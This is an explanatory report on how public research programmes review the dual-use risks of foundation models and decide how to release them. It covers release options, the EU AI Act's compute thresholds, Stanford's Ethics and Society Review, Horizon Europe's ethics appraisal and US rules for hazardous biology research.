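# Dual-use risk review and release of foundation models in public research programmes

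## What is reviewed, who reviews it, and how a model can be released

Dual-use risk review examines what harm research could do alongside its intended benefits. Biology has had such reviews for decades, mainly for work on dangerous pathogens. They now extend to foundation models, which are large artificial-intelligence models that developers train on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks, in language, biology or other fields. Companies built most of the famous ones, but universities and public institutes also build them, using grants, public supercomputers and sometimes public records. The makers of a model must decide who may have it and in what form. Reviews of that decision vary considerably in who conducts them, how early they happen and whether the reviewer can block a release.

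### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A foundation model is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. The weights and a smaller set of similar numbers are together called parameters, and training sets their values. The developer feeds the network examples in batches, and after each batch an algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A language model is usually trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The trained model is stored as a set of files, and anyone who has these files and a suitable computer can run it without asking the developer.

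The first and longest round of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is a later and much cheaper round on a smaller, chosen dataset. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. A developer can also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and somebody else can use it to undo that training.

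### Two meanings of dual use, and harm that nobody intended

In the life sciences and AI safety, dual-use research is research that can bring benefits, for instance in medicine, but that people could also misuse to cause harm. European funding rules use the term for goods and technologies that serve both civil and military users. According to the European Commission's *guidance note — research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2024), Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, cannot fund research intended for military use, though defence companies may join a project if their part is exclusively civil.

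A reviewer who checks for one meaning of dual use can easily miss the other. A university that builds a protein model for vaccine research passes the military test because its purpose is civil, but that test does not check whether a stranger could use the model to design a toxin. A speech-recognition model for a small language might interest an army but be useless for making poison. The boundary between civil and military research is also moving. *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported in June that the EU was extending its research and innovation funding to defence. In *The Guild urges safeguards as FP10 opens to dual-use research* (2026), a network of European research universities asks that such work stay a "carefully governed exception" in the next programme.

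Both meanings concern what people do with a model on purpose. Unintended consequences are harms that nobody sought, such as leaked personal data, bias against a group, or a loss of trust among the people whose records or language were used in training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misuse from accidents and describes two accidents that are relevant to any model that others build on. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards without anyone noticing, and a flaw in a widely reused model passes into everything built from it.

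Guidance written for the most advanced commercial systems covers some risks better than others. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capability and left out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. A research team that based its checklist on the 2026 edition would miss the harms that a hospital model or a minority-language model is most likely to cause. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, ask developers to identify both foreseeable misuse and foreseeable effects on people, including effects on their fundamental rights.

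Misuse and unintended harm call for different reviewers. To judge misuse, a reviewer has to assume an adversary with a certain level of skill, money and time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds that evaluations routinely leave those assumptions unstated. It also cites testimony by David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. To judge unintended harm, a reviewer needs the training data and some contact with the people it came from, and a weapons expert may have neither.

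### The release options

Developers can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that biological models have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model. One of these controls is the form of release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels between fully closed and fully open, and later writers have reused and subdivided the scale. The version below sorts the options roughly from least to most open.

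| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Read about the model, at most | Change it, delete it, or open it later |
| Hosted access | Send requests through a website or programming interface; sometimes fine-tune on the developer's servers | Watch use, filter requests, block users, correct the model or shut it down |
| Managed access | Use the model after a check on who they are, under signed conditions | Refuse or expel users; keep technical control if the weights stay on its own servers |
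| Staged release | Obtain the model in steps, starting with a smaller version or a smaller group | Decide before each step whether to go on |
| Open-weight release | Download, run, study, fine-tune, copy and pass on the model | Publish corrections and licence terms, which users may ignore |
| Fully open release | All of the above, and inspect the training data or rebuild the model | The same as for open weights |

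The order is only rough because a developer can combine managed access, which determines who gets a model, with staged release, which determines when. Staged release, which OpenAI popularised with its GPT-2 language model in 2019, gives a developer time to learn from each step, provided that somebody monitors what users do and has the authority to halt the next step.

Managed access is much stronger when users query a hosted model than when they download the weights. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and the weights were soon circulating on file-sharing networks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, take the episode as evidence that restrictions on who may download a model are hard to enforce. Few AI developers have experience in checking users, either. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether language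 models refuse hazardous biology questions, notes that systems for verifying researchers through their institutions exist in neighbouring fields but that nobody has deployed them systematically for AI biosecurity. A university that opts for managed access may therefore have to set up its own office to check users. Public institutes that host a model also need someone to run the servers and read the logs after the grant has ended.

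Most models that the press calls "open source" are only open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. Some developers attach a use-restricted licence, which forbids listed purposes but does not technically prevent anyone from using the model for them.

### Why nobody can take published weights back

Zhang places the critical boundary at the moment weights become public, after which a developer can no longer update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or switch the system off. Weights are ordinary data, so anyone who has them can make perfect copies and run them on a private machine that sends nothing back to the developer. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the copies they hold, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, though it will not stop a determined person who finds the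 files elsewhere. Fixes are also less effective, because a corrected open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it, while the operator of a hosted model can fix it once for everyone.

Tse and colleagues point out that a closed model can become open later, but an open model never becomes closed again. A developer who waits keeps both options, which is a good reason to wait when the doubts are serious. But waiting also holds back colleagues who need the model, and it protects very little if an equally capable one can already be downloaded. This is why there is interest in marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and older technologies already make possible. For example, a library that shelves a chemistry textbook adds almost no danger if every bookshop in town sells the same book, but it adds more if it holds the only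 copy.

An open-weight release cannot be reversed and anyone can alter the model afterwards, so reviewers should not rely on how it behaves on the day of release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessment under malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models in this way before publishing them in August 2025, and reported that these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which leaving it out protected against hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

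### The case for open release

Science depends on other people repeating results. Companies regularly retire their hosted models, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that this has already undermined the reproducibility of research that used them. Published weights do not change, so a researcher can rerun an experiment years later. However, rerunning a model is less than reproducing it. Researchers also need to compare a model with its training data to find out whether it amplifies a bias or merely repeats it, and whether the questions in a benchmark test were in the training set. For both purposes, a fully open release serves science far better than weights alone.

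Publishing a model's weights also lets people the developer did not choose examine the model. Members of groups likely to suffer from a model's errors have often found problems that its developers missed, and public weights let them look for such problems themselves, although publication does not guarantee that anyone will.

For poorer institutions, the argument for releasing weights is largely about money. A university that could never afford to train a model can adapt released weights to a local language and run the model on its own machines, without sending patients' notes to a foreign server. The benefit is limited because even running the largest models requires expensive hardware and skilled staff. Tse and colleagues offer this barrier as some reassurance about malicious users of frontier models, but it also excludes underfunded laboratories.

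Taxpayers have a claim on publicly funded models that they do not have on commercial ones, because they have paid for the staff and computers and, in health or language projects, may also have supplied the data. Research funders already reason this way when they require grant-holders to publish papers and datasets openly. The public's claim is strong, but it is to the benefit of the work, which a well-run hosted service can sometimes deliver without the model being released. The same public would bear the harm of a bad release, and a patient whose record was used in training has an interest in confidentiality that other taxpayers cannot waive. It seems fair to start from a presumption of openness and to expect an institution that withholds a model to give its reasons.

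### Where a public programme can act, and who decides

Barrett and colleagues advise developers to make a go/no-go decision before each major stage or investment. In a company, the same management makes all of these decisions, whereas in public research they are made by separate bodies that may never communicate with one another.

The funder reviews the project first, at the grant application. It can refuse funding or attach conditions, and it has more influence than any later body over whether the model is built. It also has the least information, because there is no model to test yet.

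The holder of the records, such as a hospital, biobank, archive or community organisation, next decides on access to data. It can refuse access or require that training take place inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where researchers work on the data and staff check whatever leaves. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes that these privacy checks also screen for biological hazards. For a foundation model, the output to be checked is the weights, which can retain traces of individual records.

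Computing time is the third point. The first round of training needs so much of it that a supercomputing centre's allocation committee could, if it chose, make a risk plan a condition of the award. The committee can also estimate the size of a run in advance. For large language models of the standard design, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

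C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps), P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to calculate the corrections. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. One with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10²³, so the smaller model needs more compute. A centre can check the figure against its own logs by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak reached.

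Under European law, the rules for a model depend on its training compute. Above 10²³ FLOP, the Commission will ordinarily regard a model that generates language, or images or video from text, as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate the model and reduce the risk. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would use 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the higher threshold. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Its guidelines place a specialised weather model outside the rules even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the same reasoning a model that writes only DNA would probably fall outside them too, even if biologists considered it hazardous.

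The fourth point is publication of the paper, which the authors and the journal's editors control. The editors can ask for hazardous details to be removed, but they have little leverage if the weights are already online.

The institution that holds the weights decides whether to release them, and in practice this can be a research group with an account on a hosting site. The AI Act exempts models used for research before they reach the market, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, making a model available for download can count as placing it on the market. A university that posts its weights may therefore become a provider with legal duties. A free and open-source licence removes some of the paperwork, but the university must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the implementation timeline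 in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and the Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models or require them to recall a model from the market. A recall can remove the weights from the developer's page and hosting sites, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded them.

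## Ethics review as a condition of funding: Stanford and Horizon Europe

A research funder can ask about possible harm before a project has spent any money, as Stanford University and the European Union both do. At Stanford, a panel of professors discusses risks to society with applicants for the university's own AI grants. In Horizon Europe, applicants fill in a standard checklist, and independent experts then examine the proposals on the funding list.

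### How Stanford's review works

Most AI research falls outside the remit of institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that approve research on human subjects at American universities. A project about an algorithm may have no human subjects, and the federal rule that governs IRBs bars them from considering the long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein traces the idea of a wider review to an email from the philosopher Debra Satz. Writing about a rejected grant application, she remarked that IRBs deal with risks to human subjects rather than risks to human society. Bernstein and Satz set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 with the political scientist Margaret Levi and the bioethicist David Magnus.

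*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). The scheme depends on a funder willing to hold back money, and its first partner was Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). HAI runs one competition for a few large grants and another for many small "seed" grants. It judges the proposals on scientific merit, passes the ones it wants to fund to the ESR, and pays nothing until the ESR has finished its review.

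Every applicant attaches a statement, usually about a page long. The first part describes risks to the society the research is aimed at, to groups within it that might suffer more than others, and to the rest of the world. In the second part, applicants state a principle that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, then identify the decisions in their own project that apply it. The founders added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

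Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, which gives instructions to applicants, includes a worked example of dual use in which authoritarian governments or employers might use a new sensing algorithm for surveillance. The example starts from the principle that the people being observed should have control, and applies it by running the algorithm on the user's own device and keeping all the data there.

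At least two professors read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from a different discipline. Panel members have come from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, history and anthropology. Each reader writes comments and rates their concern from 1 to 5. Applicants receive the comments without the readers' names and never see the scores, which the chairs use to choose proposals for discussion at a panel meeting. The panel then recommends some proposals for funding immediately and asks the other applicants for a written reply. A chair handles further correspondence, partly to protect relations between colleagues, and calls a meeting if emails are not settling the matter.

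The panel can recommend that HAI refuse a grant, but only as a last resort. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's executive leadership decides, so the ESR can delay a project but cannot veto it.

### What the first year showed

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked 16 of them (39%) for a reply: all 6 large projects and 10 of the 35 seed projects. Three of the seed teams had to reply more than once. The ESR eventually supported all 41, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several. Approving every proposal could mean that the discussions solved the problems or that the panel accepted modest promises, and the cases that Bernstein and colleagues describe contain some of both.

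One team planning remote-sensing models for sustainability research acknowledged that the armed forces of authoritarian states might use the models for mass surveillance. But it made the marginal-risk argument that such states could already collect the data to train their own. The panel answered that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, and that the team was assuming malicious users would find other datasets more attractive. The panel then passed the proposal without requiring a response.

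The panel was stricter with a project on sensing stress at work, whose applicants had said only that they would take privacy seriously. The applicants eventually promised that every paper they published would explain their design's privacy features and why those features matter. That might influence other researchers, but an employer who bought the technology could ignore it. The team behind a large project on AI tutors made firmer commitments to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present and to test it on diverse groups of pupils.

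Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed projects about whether the reviews had changed anything, and received answers from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their research, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked for a reply. The 58% estimate is rough because there were so few answers, and Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those who had passed at the first attempt would do so only if they had to.

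The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Of 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were substantial. One engineer's team was rethinking its whole project around privacy. Six more researchers expected the review to shape their work later. Five saw no effect, and the remaining one said the panel's points concerned data the team had already collected.

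These are researchers' own accounts, given after the review to the programme that had released their funding. Nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand, and a few had chosen this grant competition because it included the review. The study did not follow the projects to see whether the teams kept their promises, so it cannot show whether the ESR prevented any harm.

The panel's written comments are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's memory. Panel members raised at least one risk that the applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 seed projects, including 18 of the 25 they approved immediately. Outside readers evidently notice risks that a research team misses, even in projects they consider fairly safe. Applicants raised dual use in 10 of their statements, and the panel raised it in its comments on 8 proposals.

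Eleven of the interviewees thought that the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, although five of them wanted it to exhaust discussion first. One medical researcher doubted that the ESR had earned that authority, arguing that an IRB gets into real trouble if it approves experiments that turn out to be harmful, while the ESR would face no such consequences. Bernstein and colleagues also consider the danger to academic freedom, and answer that researchers can still look for money elsewhere. But this also means that a team with a hazardous project can avoid the review by finding another funder.

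### Later results at Stanford

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a submission to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Misuse was a concern in 61% of HAI projects, compared with 80% for bias, 60% for the worsening of existing inequalities and 26% for the exclusion of affected communities from the design of a tool.

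The figure for misuse is much higher than in the first year, but the two are hard to compare because applicants now receive a list of common risks that includes dual use, which probably leads more of them to mention it. The submission contains counts of the risks people raised, but no new estimate of how often projects changed.

One case reviewed by Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is close to the subject of biological models. A team proposed an algorithm to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. After reading the examples in the ESR's form, the researchers realised that somebody could use the algorithm to find poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted them to do more, because such a tool would attract malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that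 existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the ESR. The ESR then began work on a framework for reducing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

This kind of attention takes time, and a national funder handles far more proposals than HAI does. Bernstein and colleagues expected that with 100 or 400 proposals, staff or junior researchers would have to sort them first, which could spare the professors from reviewing about half. Stanford HAI advised the NSF against starting with a separate panel. Applicants to the NSF already describe how their work benefits society in a "Broader Impacts" statement, so the NSF could ask about harms there too and add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels.

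### The Horizon Europe ethics appraisal

Horizon Europe's ethics review starts with a self-assessment, in which applicants go through a table of ethical issues and explain how they will deal with any that apply. The table covers subjects such as human participants, personal data and animals, and slides from the European Commission (2021) mark artificial intelligence as a new entry. According to the question reproduced on the European Society of Endocrinology's page *Artificial Intelligence in Horizon Europe proposals*, applicants must say whether they will develop, deploy or use AI and, if so, whether this could raise concerns "related to human rights and values". Projects that only use somebody else's AI must also answer, because the way people deploy a system can change its ethical character, as the EU's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) explains.

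The Commission treats the potential misuse of results as an issue that cuts across all the others, and it covers the security side in a separate Security Issues Table in the application. There applicants state whether their results could help criminals or terrorists, or contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because the AI question focuses on people's rights and the security questions focus on weapons, applicants proposing a biological AI model need to connect the two themselves.

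Horizon Europe's ethics review follows the scientific review and covers only projects the EU has accepted for funding, according to the University of Zurich's factsheet *Ethics Assessment in Horizon Europe* (2025). *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the steps under the previous programme, and Horizon Europe has kept the same basic sequence. Two or more independent experts from outside the funding body screen a proposal. If it raises serious or complex issues, it goes on to a full ethics assessment.

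The experts may still review a proposal if the applicant ticks "no" to every question. At the European Research Council, which funds frontier research, staff looked through such proposals under Horizon 2020 to decide whether the experts should see them. In the Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme for researchers' training and careers, most proposals on the main funding list went to the experts automatically.

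The experts can clear a project or attach requirements, which become obligations under the grant agreement. The Commission may carry out ethics checks during the work, and the law behind Horizon Europe allows a project to be rejected or terminated if it proves ethically unacceptable. Stanford's panel has considerably less power. But the EU's procedure relies mainly on written answers, and its applicants do not get the extended conversation that some Stanford researchers found most useful.

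### The civil-only rule and the 2028–2034 programme

Horizon Europe still requires universities to focus their research exclusively on civil applications. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in HE* (2026) repeated this rule to its researchers in April. But small companies now have exceptions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) opened the European Innovation Council (EIC) Accelerator, which funds start-ups and other small firms, to products with potential military uses, as long as the work also advances their civil use. A related scheme for growing companies may now invest in critical defence technologies outright. The lawmakers argued that Europe urgently needed to strengthen its defences and that small defence firms had trouble raising private money.

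Companies have been able to apply on these terms since June 2026. EUbusiness lists artificial intelligence among the eligible technologies, with grants of up to €2.5 million and equity investments of up to €30 million. A university group with an ordinary Horizon Europe grant must keep its model civil, but a company it founds could later receive EU money to develop the same model for civil and military customers.

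The next programme, for 2028 to 2034, may go much further. When the Commission presented its proposal in July 2025, the research commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva said that Horizon would be "open to dual use by default", as Science|Business' *Horizon Europe will be dual use by default, Zaharieva says* reported. National research ministers were more cautious when they met that September. They accepted dual-use projects in a limited form and set conditions, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*.

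The member states agreed most of their negotiating position on 26 June 2026. The text, summarised in the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), would make "dual-use by design" one of the programme's general principles and let the EIC support advanced technology with a defence focus, up to a cap. A new article on research security would set out how to identify and reduce risks, with measures that could include restricting who takes part and setting requirements for results. The European University Association (EUA, 2026) welcomed some of the Council's changes but remained concerned about how open the programme would be.

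The European Parliament committee responsible for research adopted its own position on 10 November 2026, by 67 votes to 1 with 18 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reported that the full Parliament still had to approve it. Talks could begin only after the governments had completed their own mandate, including the overall level of funding. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) includes a debate on the EU's long-term budget among the highlights of the late-November session, but no vote on Horizon Europe. At the start of December 2026, dual-use by design is therefore the governments' negotiating position and not yet law.

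If it becomes law, military usefulness will no longer be a reason to reject a proposal. The questions about misuse will then matter more, because a project open to both civil and military partners can still produce something that terrorists could misuse.

### One protein model, two reviews

Suppose a university group wants to train a foundation model on protein data, use it to design vaccine components, and publish the weights for other laboratories to use. Someone else might use the same model to design a toxin. The group will work entirely on computers. Most of its data comes from public databases, with a smaller set from hospital patients. The table shows what reviewers would probably notice in each review.

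| Concern | Stanford's ESR | Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger designs a toxin with the model | Likely to come up: applicants see dual use on the list of common risks, and the panel can ask for stronger precautions | Likely to come up in the answers on misuse and weapons, if the applicants recognise the risk |
| Patients' data leaks during the research | Left to the IRB | Covered under human participants and personal data |
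| The model serves some populations much better than others | A central concern of the panel | May come up under the AI question on rights and values |
| The group has a military aim | No ban, though the panel may discuss it as a risk | Not eligible for an ordinary research grant |
| The finished model can do more than anyone expected | Not visible yet | Not visible yet |

At Stanford, the group would have to decide how to address its worry about toxins. It might leave known toxin sequences out of the training data, or offer managed access instead of publishing the weights. The panel should be wary of the promises the chemistry team first made. Publicising a model's proper uses does not stop anyone from misusing it, and the group could no longer monitor use once it published the weights. The panel might also include nobody who knows how toxins work, because its members are chosen to cover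 a broad range of disciplines. US funding rules for hazardous biology, where they apply, are separate from this review.

In Horizon Europe, much would depend on how the group filled in the form. It could honestly answer the AI question by saying that a protein model makes no decisions about people. The civil test would not flag the toxin either, so only the misuse questions would point to it. A group that thought of its work as pure vaccine research might answer "no" to those as well, and the Commission's staff or experts would then have to spot the problem themselves. If they did, they could make precautions a binding condition of the grant. The ESR would be better at getting applicants to identify the risk, while the EU would be better placed to make them act on it.

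### Reviewing a model that does not exist yet

The last row of the table is the main objection to both schemes. Reviewers read the proposal before anyone has trained the model, so they cannot test whether it designs working toxins and must rely on a forecast. The group may later change the model's size, add new data, or find that fine-tuning restores an ability it had tried to leave out.

Bernstein and colleagues chose this moment deliberately because they argue that researchers should think about their work's effects on society before settling on data, methods and partners. The interviewee who had already finished collecting data shows why. The argument is strong for the protein model, since leaving toxins out of the training data is easy while the group is still assembling it but could mean starting again after training.

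Some AI conferences review ethics at the end of a project, when researchers submit their papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that in 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. For the 2023 meeting of ICLR, another large conference, the organisers screened 190 papers that reviewers had flagged. Conference reviewers can see real results, but like journal editors they can do little about model weights that are already online.

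In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue more generally against relying on approval in advance, which they say has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. They propose adding a retrospective review of the research, which would help a funder learn from its mistakes. For an open-weight model, though, a review after release comes too late to change the release, so the useful time for a second review is after training and before publication.

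A funder can require that second review in the grant terms. For the protein model, the terms could allow the group to train but forbid it to publish the weights until named reviewers had seen test results, including results from versions that testers had deliberately fine-tuned to cause harm. The reviewers would need the power to refuse publication or require managed access. They would also need a deadline, since otherwise a slow committee could keep a harmless model from other scientists indefinitely. Because a group may finish its model in the last month of a grant, the funder would be wise to withhold some of the money until the review was over. These terms would largely answer the objection, because the first panel would no longer have to predict what the model can do, only ensure that someone tested it before release.

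Neither Stanford nor Horizon Europe routinely requires a review before a model's weights are released. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for a short update with each year's grant report, so that Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) could see whether a project had changed. This would be useful, but a group could release its weights between two reports. In the process that Stanford HAI described in 2024, the review still takes place before the grant is paid. Horizon Europe comes closer, because its experts could make a pre-release review a requirement for a particular project and the Commission could check that the group complied. However, the experts would have to think of this themselves, because publishing a model's weights does not automatically trigger a new ethics review.

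## US funding rules for dual-use biology and their treatment of computer models

Since 2012, the US government has had special rules for the riskiest biology research it funds, and a university that breaks them can lose its research funding. The rules were designed for laboratories that handle living material and are poorly suited to in silico research, which is done entirely on computers. A policy issued in 2024 encouraged universities to review models that could help design dangerous agents, but its replacement, dated July 2026, does not.

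### The laboratory rules of 2024

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged three earlier policies and sorted hazardous experiments into two categories. Category 1 covered work on listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus and ricin. An experiment qualified if experts would expect it to have one of nine outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment, and if somebody could misuse the results with little or no modification. Category 2 covered a smaller set of experiments that could produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning one that researchers have made more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity.

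The lead researcher assessed the work first. A university panel, the institutional review entity, checked that assessment, weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The experiments could not start until the funding agency approved the plan, and Category 2 work also went to a panel in the agency's parent department. A university that ignored the process could lose funding for the project and for its other life-science research.

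The people who would have run these reviews found the text hard to use. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's goals but complained of unclear terms, missing guidance and unfunded administrative work. They expected universities to apply the rules differently. COGR, an association of American research universities, also warned of "substantial new burdens". The policy never took effect, so neither source can show whether it would have made anyone safer.

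### A voluntary review for models

Section 6.2.2 of the 2024 policy contained voluntary provisions on computer models. It encouraged universities to oversee in silico research, regardless of who funded it, if the work could produce models "directly enabling" somebody to design a new toxin, a new biological agent or a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The university would assess the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, write a mitigation plan that included how to share results and datasets responsibly.

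The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) stated that the policy "does not cover in silico research", but discussed the example of a tool that predicts which genetic changes would make a virus more virulent or help it escape antibodies. The developers of such a tool could work through the same questions as laboratory researchers, and consult their funding agency and their university's security and computing staff. They might then publish in full, in part or not at all.

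Those three choices suit a scientific paper better than a model. The guidance did not specify whether partial publication of a model meant publishing a paper without the weights or releasing the weights only to checked users. The words "directly enabling" also left it unclear whether the guidance covered general models. Developers do not build broad genome models to design pathogens, but someone might fine-tune one for that purpose. Still, the suggested review had two merits that the funders' reviews at Stanford and in Europe mostly lack. It dealt specifically with biological design, and it covered the release of the model as well as the start of the project.

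### Executive Order 14292

President Trump rescinded the 2024 policy on 5 May 2025, one day before it was due to take effect, by signing Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order also suspended federal funding for work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. It started a 120-day review to replace the policy, according to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the record of a workshop held a month before the order. The replacement took more than 14 months.

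In the meantime the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, paused projects. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, puts the number at 40, about half of them related to tuberculosis. The 2024 policy had deliberately left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list. According to its guidance, the exempted pathogens generally had safeguards such as several kinds of effective drug.

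### How the 2026 process works

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July and became public on 28 July. It has no list of pathogens. It bars federal money for research on any biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the work could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen. Research that could potentially lead to one of them may still receive money, but only after this review:

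1. Before applying, the lead researcher decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and the university's institutional review entity write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The entity needs at least five members with relevant life-science expertise and no conflict of interest. A separate university official certifies that the application is truthful.
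3. The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for hazardous projects that the researchers have missed. If it is considering a potentially dangerous project for funding, it asks the university for a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan.
4. A single independent third-party review body, serving the whole government, examines the documents and makes a recommendation. It should finish within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in an expedited review for an emergency or a matter of national security.
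5. The funding agency makes the decision. If it pays, the university's panel reviews the mitigation plan at least once a year. A researcher whose work may have crossed into the banned category must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The third-party body is independent of any one funder, but federal agencies set it up, and its members include officials as well as outside experts. The agency funding the research does not have to follow the body's recommendation.

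The 2026 policy also changes the purpose of the mitigation plan, which must now alter the experiment so that nobody carries out the banned kind of research. Under the 2024 policy, an agency could approve a dangerous experiment, with precautions, if it judged that the benefits justified the risks. A footnote in the 2026 policy makes the change less clear by adding that reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网.

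Most attestations will presumably be negative, with the researcher declaring that the project falls outside both definitions. The third-party body may audit up to 25% of these negative attestations at random each year. At that rate, a researcher who filed one false attestation a year for five years would have a 76% chance of facing at least one audit (1 − 0.75⁵). But there is no minimum rate, and at 5% the chance would fall to 23%.

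A researcher or university that violates the policy can lose current federal funding and be barred from life-science grants for up to five years, and the government may treat a researcher's violation as the university's own. Failing to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can bring the same penalties as lying, which gives universities a reason to avoid borderline work. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research, 虎嗅网 reports.

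### What was due by December 2026

The third-party body was due by 18 October 2026, and lists of the foreign "entities of concern" by 17 November. The deadline for the agencies' own guidance is less clear, because one passage of the policy allows 120 days (17 November) and another allows 180 (16 January 2027). NIH adopted the shorter period in its notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

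A search in early December 2026 found neither the lists nor any agency's guidance. Officials might have finished the lists without releasing them, since they have to publish them only "as appropriate". The missing guidance is delaying research, because NIH is keeping the suspended projects on hold until its own requirements are in place.

Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their panels, but it is unclear which of them need one. CITI Program, which trains research staff in compliance, points out that one part of the policy requires a panel only where federally funded work could be dangerous, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal life-science funding. An institute that only builds computer models would need a panel under the second requirement but probably not under the first.

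### The clause on computational research

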